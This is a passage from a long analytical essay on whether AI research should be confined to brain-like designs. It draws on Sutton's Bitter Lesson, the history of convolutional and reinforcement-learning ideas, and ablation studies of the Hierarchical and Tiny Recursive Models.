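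Aircraft designs were also unusually easy to test. In 1901 the Wrights tested up to 200 model wings in a small wind tunnel they had built, and could reject a bad shape in minutes. The closest equivalent in AI is a small training run, which is a decent guide to larger runs of the same design but a poor guide to abilities that appear only at scale. Flight is also only one invention. The Swiss engineer who invented Velcro copied the hooks of a burr quite closely, and neither example is enough to show whether AI researchers should copy the brain.

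### What The Bitter Lesson opposes

The usual evidence that other designs are better comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) drew on seventy years of AI research to argue that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin". Researchers tend to work as if they will always have the computing power they have now. Building in human knowledge is then one of the few ways to improve a system, and it helps for a while. But the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, and before long a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes the carefully built one.

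Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had spent years trying to program human understanding of the game into computers. He describes similar histories in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks search and learning are the methods that can keep making use of more computation.

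In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton objects to building "how we think we think" into AI systems, meaning the contents of our minds as we understand them, such as our ideas about space and objects. He considers those contents too complex to write down, and wants researchers to build in only methods that let a machine discover such things for itself. People often cite the essay against brain-inspired AI in general, but he isn't objecting to neuroscience. In his vision example, he says that successful modern networks kept convolution, which came from studies of the visual cortex.

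Some proposals from neuroscience conflict with Sutton's bitter lesson. Fellous and colleagues ask whether AI should begin with innate concepts of space, time, quantity and relations, which is close to what Sutton warns against. Searching for the cortex's learning rule is compatible with the lesson, because such a rule would be the kind of method Sutton wants, provided that it keeps improving with more computation. A design that copies the brain's division into regions is harder to classify, because it leaves the contents to learning but fixes by hand which part learns what.

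Brooks replied within days, in a post called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved into the design of the network. Convolution, for example, builds in the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation plus general methods keeps winning but asks for what range of problems. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can generate as many practice games as needed. The proofs of 2026 extended the range a long way, but proofs are also something a computer can check.

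Some people cite Sutton in favour of language models, but in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he doubted that these models were a clean example of his lesson. Although they use enormous amounts of computation, they also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge from text, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. His doubts look less convincing after 2026, though companies now train language models partly by trial and error, which is his own method. He plainly thinks that AI researchers can learn from animals, since he said in the same interview that if they understood a squirrel, they would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

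### What came from neuroscience

Neural networks descend from McCulloch and Pitts's model of nerve cells. The vision scientist Shimon Ullman described deep networks in *Science* in 2019 as the outcome of a "highly reductionist approach" to the brain's circuits. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) traces convolutional networks back to the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's learning machine of the 1950s.

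Convolutional networks are the clearest case of borrowing from the brain. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) matches several parts of these networks to discoveries about vision. The brain processes images in stages, which suggested using many layers. Neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, which suggested convolution. Some cells respond to an edge only in one exact place, while others respond to it anywhere nearby. Engineers imitated the second kind with max pooling, which keeps the strongest response from each small neighbourhood.

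In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima combined these ideas in a network called the neocognitron, which, unlike the brain, used the same weights at every position. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this kind to read handwritten postal codes, using a learning algorithm with no known counterpart in the brain. A strict rule allowing only brain-like designs would have forbidden both the shared weights and the learning algorithm, and so would have blocked the best example of brain-inspired AI.

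Reinforcement learning has a more roundabout history. Its central algorithm, temporal difference learning, grew out of experiments in which animals learn that one event predicts another. The learner keeps an estimate $V$ of the reward it can expect from each situation. After every step it computes the error

$$\delta = r + V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}},$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received, and it raises or lowers $V_{\text{now}}$ in proportion. (The full version also discounts later rewards.) Imagine a dog that hears a bell and then gets food worth 1. At first the dog expects nothing, so the food produces an error of 1. After many repetitions, the bell itself has a value of 1. The food now produces an error of $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, while an unexpected bell produces an error of $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$. If the food fails to arrive, the error is $-1$.

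Neuroscientists later found that dopamine-releasing cells fire in much this pattern. According to Stanford HAI, reinforcement learning dramatically changed how they interpreted the basal ganglia, the deep brain structures that receive this signal. The idea came from animal behaviour and became an algorithm before it helped anyone make sense of the cells, so waiting for the recordings would have delayed the algorithm.

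Backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all neural networks, owes much more to calculus. Take a chain of two connections with strengths $w_1$ and $w_2$, so that an input $x$ produces the output $y = w_2 w_1 x$. If the correct output is $t$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$, then the effect on the loss of a small change in $w_1$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (y - t)\, w_2\, x.$$

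To correct the first connection, the algorithm needs the strength of the second. Software can look this up, but a synapse can use only what physically reaches it, such as the activity of the two cells it joins and nearby chemical signals. Stanford HAI says that how the brain works out which of its 100 trillion synapses contributed to an error is probably one of the biggest open questions in both neuroscience and AI, so AI researchers would still be waiting if they had insisted on an answer first.

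The transformer also came from engineering. A team at Google introduced it in 2017 for translation, and chose a design without loops so that it would train faster. The origin of its attention mechanism is disputed. Stanford HAI traces attention in neural networks to the human attentional system. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who introduced attention into machine translation with two colleagues in 2014, later said the idea came from translation exercises at school, in which his eyes went back and forth between two texts. Accounts also differ on dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. Stanford HAI attributes it to the randomness of real neurons, but the main paper on dropout, from 2014, compares it to the mixing of genes in sexual reproduction.

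Zador and colleagues call neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, examined such claims and found that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas "flowed mostly in the other direction". The disagreement depends partly on the period considered. Neuroscience supplied several of AI's founding ideas, but it's hard to name one from the past fifteen years that the leading systems depend on.

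### What citations can show

In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra treats citations between papers in the two fields as signs of influence. He finds that the connection is growing but narrow. Neuroscience mostly borrows tools from AI, such as software for analysing recordings, while much of what AI borrows from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte thinks the machinery behind AI's recent achievements owes "surprisingly little" to neuroscience, although he still considers the brain the only known fully general intelligence.

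This fits the history of convolution and reinforcement learning, but citations are an imperfect record of influence. Engineers who use an artificial neuron don't cite McCulloch and Pitts, because the idea is now too familiar to need a reference. The Transmitter also published replies to Duarte, including an argument that citation graphs may underestimate what AI owes to neuroscience, partly because people bring ideas with them when they change fields. Hassabis, for instance, was a neuroscientist before he ran an AI laboratory, and reference lists don't show how that affected his judgment. Papers can also overstate the influence, since researchers sometimes mention the brain in an introduction to make an ordinary method sound more interesting.

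The share of AI papers that draw on neuroscience can also fall while their number rises. To use invented figures, if 100 of 10,000 AI papers drew on neuroscience in one year and 300 of 100,000 did some years later, the share would have fallen by 70 per cent while the number tripled. Someone worried that AI is abandoning the brain would quote the share, while someone asking whether brain-inspired research is healthy would quote the total.

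The argument about speed depends on how long AI would have taken without the brain as a model, which no source can establish. Engineers were already sliding small filters across images for other purposes, so they might well have invented convolutional networks without drawing on the visual cortex, only a few years later than they did. They might also have taken decades to think of stacking the filters in layers.

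*Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (Sussillo, 2026), an interview with a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta's Reality Labs, suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still reveal something useful to AI in the long term. If that is right, a rule adopted now that limited research to brain-like designs would make AI researchers depend on neuroscience when it has the least to offer them. Another article in The Transmitter, *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, predicts that the two fields will continue to diverge.

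### Chips and the choice of designs

Designs unlike the brain may have succeeded partly by luck. In a 2020 essay, the AI researcher Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for when an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better. Neural networks are her main example. The essential algorithms existed by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them badly. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team trained a similar network with a few graphics chips, originally developed for video games.

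Graphics chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, and much worse at irregular work. Suppose a layer has a million weights and, as in the brain, only 2 per cent of the neurons feeding into it are active at any moment. Only 20,000 of the weights then matter, and a neuromorphic chip could ignore the rest. A graphics chip normally multiplies all million, zeros included. Programmers can make it skip the zeros, which cuts the number of multiplications fiftyfold, but if each remaining one took a hundred times as long, the layer would take twice as long to compute.

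The brain's loops also suit these chips badly. A recurrent network reading 1,000 tokens must finish each token before it starts the next, so most of the chip sits idle. During training, a transformer can process all 1,000 positions at once because the whole text is already available. It does more arithmetic, since attention compares about half a million pairs of tokens, but it finishes sooner.

The record therefore doesn't establish that brain-like designs are inherently worse, since different designs might have succeeded on other hardware. Stanford HAI suggests that if researchers found the brain's local learning rules, neuromorphic chips could train networks with far less of the communication that backpropagation requires. But the objection is about the speed of research, and researchers have to use existing chips. Years spent developing a new kind of chip and its software would be part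 of the delay.

### Choosing a route without knowing

Experts have often been wrong about which methods would work. After Kasparov's defeat, according to Sutton, computer chess researchers whose approach had lost said that brute force was not a general strategy. In 2018, Stanford HAI called training networks from random weights "likely an infeasible path" to more general humanlike intelligence, and in 2026 networks trained that way proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) reread a book of essays in which neuroscientists made predictions in 2014. He found that they had sometimes been right that a capability was worth having but wrong about which method would provide it, and concluded that "we are very bad at predicting exponential technology".

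Scaling curves let companies forecast the gains from a larger model of a familiar kind, so "nobody can tell" is a little too strong. The curves are much less useful for choosing between different kinds of model.

This uncertainty doesn't automatically count against the rule. Suppose that the brain-like route would certainly take 20 years, while some other route would either take five years or never work at all. Researchers who have to follow the brain finish in year 20. Researchers who are free to choose can try the other route for five years and, if it fails, switch to the brain and finish in year 25. If $p$ is the chance that the other route works, freedom is faster on average when

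$$5p + 25(1 - p) < 20,$$

that is, when $p$ is more than one in four. At even odds the average is 15 years, a saving of five.

The time saving depends on researchers abandoning an approach that fails. Suppose the field splits permanently into two equal camps, and half the effort means half the speed. If the other route works, it takes ten years. If it doesn't, the brain-like camp needs 40. At even odds the average is 25 years, which is slower than under the rule. Real researchers probably fall between these cases, because careers and reputations make it hard to abandon a method, but funding tends to move towards whatever has just succeeded.

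### What the rule would forbid

How much the rule would delay anyone depends mostly on how strictly it defines "brain-like".

| What counts as brain-like | What the rule forbids | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed copy of a brain | Every AI system in use | Decades |
| The brain's large-scale organisation | Today's language models | Long, unless someone soon works out how the cortex learns |
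| Chips that imitate neurons | Training on graphics chips | As long as it takes to develop the new chips and their software |
| At least one algorithm borrowed from the brain | A transformer with no borrowed part | Small, because engineers could add one |
| Some training on brain recordings | Models trained only on other data | Small, apart from the cost of the recordings |
| Any network of simple connected units | Programs such as Deep Blue | Almost none |

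The delays are judgments rather than measurements, but their ranking is fairly reliable. Under the strictest definition, researchers working on other designs would have to stop for decades, even if the timetable that Fellous and colleagues hope for is met. Under the looser definitions, a company could comply by adding a convolutional stage to a transformer or a few hours of brain scans to its training data.

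The real disagreement is about the second row, because it describes what Byrnes and George mean by brain-like AI. The delay there depends on how soon someone understands the cortex, how much a brain-inspired organisation improves a system in controlled tests, and how the rule treats departures from the brain. Fukushima, for example, based his network on the visual cortex, then gave it shared weights because they were useful. If the rule allows changes like that, researchers can move far from the brain over twenty years, and the rule may end up restricting little. If it forbids them, it delays brain-inspired research too.

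### A field confined to transformers

The four premises apply equally well to transformers. Many workable designs are not transformers, some of them may be better, and nobody can tell which. A field that works only on transformers won't find them. The linguist and AI researcher Remi van Trijp similarly warns, in *History of Ideas in the Science of AI*, that today's dominant methods crowd out alternatives. He describes AI as a living web of ideas in which seemingly abandoned approaches can recombine and become useful again. Neural networks are a good example, since most AI researchers ignored them for long stretches before 2012. Fellous and colleagues ask how NeuroAI could help identify "paradigm cartels".

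No law requires anyone to build transformers, whereas the proposed rule would ban alternatives to brain-like designs. Researchers who disagree with the focus on transformers can leave and raise money for other approaches, as the founders of Flapping Airplanes did. When thousands of people work on one design, they share software, and a technique that one laboratory discovers usually works in the others. A ban on alternatives would not by itself create these advantages.

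A new design still has to compete with one that engineers have tuned since 2017, on chips that manufacturers now build with that older design in mind. Finding out whether the new design is better may require an expensive training run, which investors are reluctant to fund without evidence that only the run can provide. Investors also had less reason to expect a brain-like rival to win as vision models became less like the brain, or at least stopped becoming more like it. A promising design could therefore go untested for years.

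Advocates of brain-like AI can therefore use the critics' own argument to ask for a larger share of the money and computing power, but not all of it. The earlier arithmetic also applies with the roles reversed. If transformers were sure to succeed in 20 years and a brain-like design had more than a one in four chance of succeeding in five, trying the brain-like design first would be faster on average.

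## What brain-inspired designs add when they are tested

Advocates who want more money and computing power for brain-inspired designs need evidence that these designs work better than ordinary ones and that the part borrowed from the brain is the reason. The second is harder to show, because a new model usually differs from older ones in many ways at once.

Researchers test what a brain-inspired part contributes with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system. If the model scores just as well with an ordinary component in its place, the brain-inspired part doesn't explain the score. Removing a part often also removes parameters and computation, and a model with less of either may do worse whatever the part did, so a fair comparison keeps both the same.

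Ablations also bear on whether engineers are free to drop an idea borrowed from the brain when something else works better, or are bound to keep it. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a good test case because its developers borrowed several ideas from the brain and other researchers then removed them one at a time.

### A slow module and a fast one

HRM came from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, in June 2025. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, started from the observation that higher regions of the cortex work on longer timescales than lower ones, so that slow regions can guide fast ones. They built two small transformers of four layers each, a slow module meant for planning and a fast one meant for detailed work. Each module keeps a running list of numbers, called its state. If $x$ is the puzzle, $z_L$ the fast state and $z_H$ the slow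 one, the updates are

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L + z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H + z_L).$$

The fast module updates twice, then the slow one updates once, and this cycle runs twice. These six updates make up one pass. An output layer then turns the slow module's state into a complete answer.

An outer loop runs this whole process up to 16 times. Each new pass starts from the states in which the previous one ended, so the model can keep correcting its answer. During training, the algorithm compares the answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the weights. A puzzle can go through the equivalent of 384 layers, although the model has only eight distinct transformer layers and 27 million parameters.

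Its best-known results were on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and then a new grid to change in the same way. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. A solver has two attempts and must get every cell right. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder rules, which often combine several steps.

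HRM scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored 21%, and o3-mini-high, a far larger OpenAI language model, scored 34.5%. But Wang and colleagues say they changed two things to get from 21% to 40.3%. They added the two modules and a mechanism that decides how many passes to run.

Wang and colleagues also found a resemblance between HRM and real brains. In the mouse cortex, activity in higher regions varies in about 2.25 times as many independent ways as activity in lower regions. In the trained HRM, the corresponding ratio between the slow and fast states was about 3, while in an untrained copy the two were nearly equal. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Testing whether the slow and fast modules cause the high scores required removing them.

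### What the ablations found

Two months later, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, did so. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* first checked the scores. HRM got 41% on the public puzzles and 32% on 100 hidden ones. The drop isn't alarming, because nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty and the hidden score has a standard error of almost 5 points. On ARC-AGI-2 the model scored 2%, which is two or three puzzles out of 120.

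The analysts then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of parameters, and left the rest of the system unchanged. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM, and the two scored the same when the outer loop ran only once. The outer loop mattered much more than the two-module design. A single round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it.

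The models in this comparison had the same number of parameters but did different amounts of computation. HRM runs its modules several times in each pass, and ARC Prize suggests that this extra computation may explain part of the remaining gap. The transformer was also at a disadvantage because it had not been tuned. HRM's division into slow and fast modules therefore probably contributed less than 5 points.

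Most of the benefit of the loop came from training with it. A model trained with up to 16 passes, but limited to one during the test, scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with only one. Training the model to improve its own answers seems to have made its first answers better too.

Much of the score also came from training on examples from the puzzles used in the test. HRM never receives a puzzle's examples alongside the test grid. Instead, each puzzle has a label, and during training the model learns from the examples which change goes with which label. When ARC Prize trained it only on examples from the 400 puzzles it would be tested on, without the answers to their test grids, it still scored 31%. The rules allow this, but a person can solve an ARC puzzle within minutes of first seeing it, while HRM can't attempt one until someone has trained it on that puzzle's examples.

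Later studies mostly agree that the hierarchy adds little. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version with no slow module and a fast module of eight layers instead of four, which did as well as the original or slightly better and ran faster. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained transformers of about HRM's size on very hard Sudoku puzzles. Two versions that looped but had only one state solved 51.4% and 48.4% of the test puzzles, comparable to HRM, while a transformer that ran once solved at most 0.4%. The looped models' scores are somewhat inflated because they were taken from the point in training when each model did best on the test puzzles. The first model had fallen to 25.4% two epochs after its best result. Even so, this selection can't explain the gap between the looped models and the one that ran once.

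Rodrigues and Kang also altered HRM's states while it ran. In Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution, roughly as HRM's designers intended. In mazes, replacing the fast state with one from a different maze ruined about half of the valid paths from the fifth pass onwards, while replacing the slow state did little harm until the end. The fast module therefore held the route that the slow module was designed to plan.

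### The Tiny Recursive Model

In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal went further and dropped the biology altogether. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) criticized the HRM paper for relying on biological arguments and including no ablation table, which made it hard to tell which parts helped. It also explained the two states more simply, with the slow one as the current answer and the fast one as the working, like notes beside a sum.

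Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network for both jobs. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40% and 5% for HRM. Both models trained on only 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles, plus reshuffled copies. On the test puzzles, a version of TRM with 5 million parameters and no attention scored 87.4%, compared with 55.0% for HRM, but that version solved none of the mazes. The version used for ARC scored 74.7% on Sudoku.

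Jolicoeur-Martineau did publish a table of ablations, and the results are unusually informative.

| Version | Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks instead of one | 82.4% |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| Errors traced back through the last two updates only | 56.5% |
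| HRM | 55.0% |

Restoring separate networks for the two jobs lowered the score by 5 points. This is limited evidence against the hierarchy, because two networks have twice as many parameters as one, and a larger network can memorise 1,000 puzzles. Doubling the layers also doubled the parameters, and it lowered the score by even more. Having two states did help, so HRM's developers were right about that, whether or not their reason was sound.

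By far the largest drop comes from a change to the training method. Backpropagation normally traces an error back through all the steps that produced it, but HRM does so for only the last two of its six updates. This saves memory, and Wang and colleagues also argued that a brain is unlikely to keep a complete record of its past activity to learn from. TRM traces errors through a full round of seven updates. With the shorter trace restored, TRM scored 31 points lower and was barely better than HRM, so in this case keeping to what a brain could plausibly do greatly reduced performance.

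The shortcut also had a mathematical justification, which assumed that the states settle to a fixed point before the error is traced. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM violates this assumption. They also found that the model can settle at several points, some of them wrong, and tends to stay at the first one it reaches, a behavior they call guessing.

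TRM gets stuck in a similar way. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) addresses this by running TRM 100 times on each puzzle with random noise in its state, then keeping the answer to which the model's own stopping signal gave the highest probability of being correct. This raised the Sudoku score from 87.3% to 98.75% with no further training. On a collection of pencil puzzles, the method reached 91.2%, while the best language model of early 2026 solved 34.7% when it answered directly. TRM had trained on puzzles of those types, and the language models may not have. On ARC-AGI-2, the score for two attempts stayed at 9.72%.

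Language models have since scored far higher on ARC than these small networks. In February 2026 Google reported 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a general-purpose model that takes a long time to produce each answer. It is vastly larger than TRM and costs far more to run.

### Is the loop brain-like?

Wang and colleagues credited the brain with much more of HRM's design than the hierarchy. They traced the loops to feedback connections in the cortex, the practice of correcting the model after each pass to brain rhythms that regulate learning, and the stopping mechanism to the difference between quick and deliberate thought. Critics of HRM sometimes write as if removing the hierarchy removed the brain's influence, but on this account TRM is still brain-inspired, and the strong effect of the outer loop is a success for neuroscience.

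The trouble is that repeated refinement is much older than neuroscience. To find the square root of 2, the Babylonian method starts with a guess $g$ and keeps replacing it:

$$g \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g + \frac{2}{g}\right).$$

Starting from a guess of 1, this method gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, which matches the square root of 2 to four decimal places. In AI, ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer combined a loop with a learned stopping rule several years before HRM. An engineer could easily have built TRM without knowing about the cortex.

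TRM shares an idea with the brain, and with much of numerical mathematics, but it doesn't copy the brain's organisation. It counts as brain-like if one shared algorithm is enough. A stricter rule requiring separate slow and fast regions and biologically plausible learning would have allowed HRM but excluded TRM, which is smaller and performed better.

The loop also matters less on some tasks than on others. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) read out TRM's answers after each step. It scored 38.25% after the first and 40.5% after the fourth. Voting raised the score far more, from 29.25% to 40%. The usual voting procedure runs the model on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and takes the most common answer. When the researchers gave the model the wrong puzzle labels, it solved none of the puzzles.

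TRM's performance also depends on what is inside the loop. The version without attention scored 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1, against 44.6% for the version with it. But attention can be combined with other mechanisms. Wang and Reid (*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, 2026) replaced TRM's transformer blocks with a mixture of attention and Mamba-2, a different way of passing information along a sequence, while keeping the number of parameters almost the same. The score for two attempts rose from 43.88% to 45.88%.

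### The same ideas in language models

Puzzle grids are a narrow test, and in May 2026 HRM's developers moved to text. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained for about $1,500. The model competed with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had trained on 100 to 900 times as much text.

Wang and colleagues had changed the training as well as the architecture. HRM-Text trained on pairs of questions and answers and learned to predict only the answers, rather than the whole text. Its attention also covered both earlier and later words within the question. They tested these changes separately, on an ordinary transformer and on HRM, with equal computation. The scores below are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

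| Training | MMLU: transformer | MMLU: HRM | GSM8K: transformer | GSM8K: HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict everything | 40.6 | 43.7 | 48.4 | 66.2 |
| Predict answers only | 47.7 | 50.6 | 69.8 | 79.9 |
| Answers only, two-way attention | 53.2 | 60.7 | 75.1 | 84.5 |

The brain-inspired architecture adds between 3 and 8 points on MMLU. On GSM8K it adds 18 points with ordinary training but only 9 with the best training. A component's contribution therefore depends on the rest of the system, so a single ablation can give a misleading figure. The training changes alone added 13 and 27 points to the ordinary transformer's scores, so they contributed more to the headline result than the architecture did. Much larger models also wrote some of the training questions and answers, and the $1,500 doesn't include the cost of building those models.

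Still, these results are the best evidence so far for using two modules. HRM-Text scored 82.2 on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, while a looped transformer using the same amount of computation scored 76.2. TRM, which uses a single shared network, trained unstably at 1 billion parameters and scored only 67.6 on GSM8K, though Wang and colleagues had halved its repetitions to keep the computation equal. A single network may be worse than two modules when trained on 40 billion tokens of text, even though it was better when trained on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles.

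An independent test of a slightly different design points the other way. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained looped language models with 730 million parameters on 336 billion tokens. When they added a slow state and a fast one and kept everything else fixed, including the number of updates, three of ten benchmark scores rose by more than a point and three fell by more than a point. The largest change was a fall from 29.2 to 22.0 on difficult mathematics problems. But both states shared one network, whereas HRM gives each its own, and Huang and colleagues were still testing that version. They also had no repeat runs to show how much scores vary by chance.

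Their experiments show more clearly what loops are good for. On GSM8K, an ordinary model with 28 layers scored 29.1. A looped model with the same number of parameters, which reused its middle layers to do as much computation as a 112-layer model, scored 62.0. An ordinary model with 112 separate layers scored 64.2. Since the looped model nearly matched the 112-layer model with far fewer parameters, the loop mainly saves memory. Matching only the number of parameters, as in the HRM ablation, would have made looping look like a much bigger advance.

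### Wires, dendrites and spikes

HRM's developers hoped that organising a model like the brain would make it better at reasoning. Other researchers apply the brain's constraints to models, hoping to make them use fewer resources. In *AI needs the constraints of the human brain*, Akarca draws on the neuroscientist Ramón y Cajal's proposal that nervous systems conserve material, space and time. Brains have to balance the benefits of activity against the energy it uses, and Akarca argues that modern AI models barely reflect this.

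In 2023, Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues tested the idea in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They gave each of 100 units in a recurrent network a position in an imaginary box, and trained the network to make

$$\text{task error} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\, d_{ij}\, c_{ij}$$

as small as possible. Here $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between two units, $d_{ij}$ the distance between them, and $c_{ij}$ a measure of how easily signals travel between them through the network as a whole. The number $\gamma$ sets the price of wiring. The task was to remember a goal and then choose which of two moves led towards it.

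The baseline network was penalized for the strength of its connections but not for their length. Both kinds of network could learn the task. Those penalized for length developed tight local clusters with a few long links, as brains do, and represented the task with less activity, but they were not much more accurate. The networks had 100 units, and the distances between units were simulated. The design would save real resources only on a chip where long connections use more of them.

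A neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites. Each branch can do a small calculation before the cell body combines the results, whereas a standard artificial unit just adds up all its inputs. Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi (*Nature Communications*, 2025) built networks with artificial branches that each receive only a few of the inputs, which reduces the number of weights. If 1,000 branches each sample 16 pixels of a 784-pixel image, they need 16,000 weights, while 1,000 units that each receive every pixel need 784,000.

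On several datasets of small images, such as handwritten characters and clothing, these networks matched or beat standard ones with far fewer weights and were less prone to memorising their training data. But the standard networks were mostly fully connected. Convolutional networks already limit each unit to a small patch of the image, so engineers have had part of this benefit since the 1980s.

Spiking networks copy the brief pulses with which neurons communicate, so a neuromorphic chip can skip the units that aren't firing. In 2023, Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues released SpikeGPT, a spiking language model with up to 216 million parameters. It performed about as well as ordinary language models of similar size on the tests they chose. They estimated that it would need about 20 times fewer operations on neuromorphic hardware, but most of that saving disappears on graphics chips.

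SpikingBrain, a Chinese project from 2025, is much larger. Its 7-billion-parameter model began responding to an input of 4 million tokens more than 100 times faster than an ordinary transformer. The speedup came from replacing standard attention with kinds whose computation grows more slowly with the length of the text, rather than from the spikes. The spikes kept about 69 per cent of the activity silent, which could save energy. The model also started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model from Alibaba, and recovered only about 90 per cent of its performance, so the result provides little evidence about how well a spiking model would learn from scratch.

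### From small tests to the largest models

Claude Mythos is rumoured to have about 10 trillion parameters, 10,000 times as many as HRM-Text and over a million times as many as TRM. An ablation of a small model can show why that model succeeded, and so whether its success is a reason to expect the brain-inspired part to help in other models. But it is much weaker evidence about what that part would do in a model with 10 trillion parameters.

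The advantage of a brain-inspired design can shrink with scale because a good inductive bias matters most when data are scarce. CORnet-S lost its early lead in brain alignment in this way. Suppose a brain-inspired model has a loss of 3.0 and an ordinary one 3.1, and each tenfold increase in computation lowers the first loss by 5 per cent and the second by 7 per cent. The brain-inspired model is still ahead after one increase, at 2.85 to 2.88, but behind after two, at 2.71 to 2.68. Even a careful ablation of the smallest models alone could not have predicted this reversal.

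Conversely, a part that does nothing for a 9 by 9 Sudoku grid might help a model keep to a plan through weeks of work, but no one has tested HRM or TRM on anything like that. An energy saving that is trivial for 100 units would be worth billions of dollars across the world's data centres if it held at larger scale.

Huang and colleagues propose repeating the same controlled comparison at a series of model sizes to see whether the gap grows or shrinks. The smallest runs are affordable, since one like HRM-Text costs about $1,500. But a model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much data, needs about 10,000 times the computation. At the same prices, each run would cost about $15 million, and a fair ablation needs at least two runs.

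## The argument from general-purpose computing

A brain-like design could lose most head-to-head tests against other designs and still be worth building. People who think so often point to the computer, and their argument has four steps:

1. A general-purpose computer is slower or costlier at almost any single task than a circuit built for that task.
2. The computer transformed the world anyway.
3. The brain is general in a similar way.
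4. So a brain-like machine could transform the world without being the best at anything.

The last step is compatible with superintelligence. A laptop uses far more energy per addition than the circuit in a pocket calculator, yet it adds much faster than any person. Similarly, a brain-like machine could lose to specialised systems at their own tasks, such as chess, and still far exceed the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. But the argument gives no reason to expect this, since computers changed the world for decades without coming close to superintelligence.

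### Two readings of one history

Critics of the brain template argue instead that computers mattered because the hardware leaves the choice of program open. A firm that bought a computer for its payroll could later use it to design bridges without asking the manufacturer. If a 1946 law had limited computers to calculating artillery tables, an important use at the time, nobody would now have word processors or language models. A rule that allowed only brain-like AI would close off other designs in the same way.

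The supporters' reading is a reason to build brain-like machines, and it counters the objection that they should be rejected solely because specialised machines outperform them. It is not a reason to stop other research. The critics' reading supports the claim about research speed but is irrelevant to how capable a brain-like machine could become. Both conclusions can be right, since a government could fund brain-like research without banning other approaches.

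Supporters of the restriction can reply that the computer industry benefited from uniformity. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) describes how, for decades, users had strong reasons to standardise on fast-improving universal processors rather than design their own. A program for a common processor could run on millions of machines. A single brain-like learner might work similarly, with a fixed design that could learn many different things. That is a fair point, but buyers chose the common processors because they were good value, and engineers stayed free to change what was inside them, whereas a 1945 law requiring von Neumann's vacuum tubes would have kept out the transistor.

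### Why one design for everyone paid

A machine can be universal in theory and still have few uses. ENIAC, an American computer from 1946, could in principle carry out any calculation, but its operators mainly used it to compute artillery tables. According to Thompson and Spanuth, the operators had to rewire it by hand for even a slightly different calculation. Computers that stored their instructions in memory removed this obstacle, because operators could load a new program instead of rewiring the machine.

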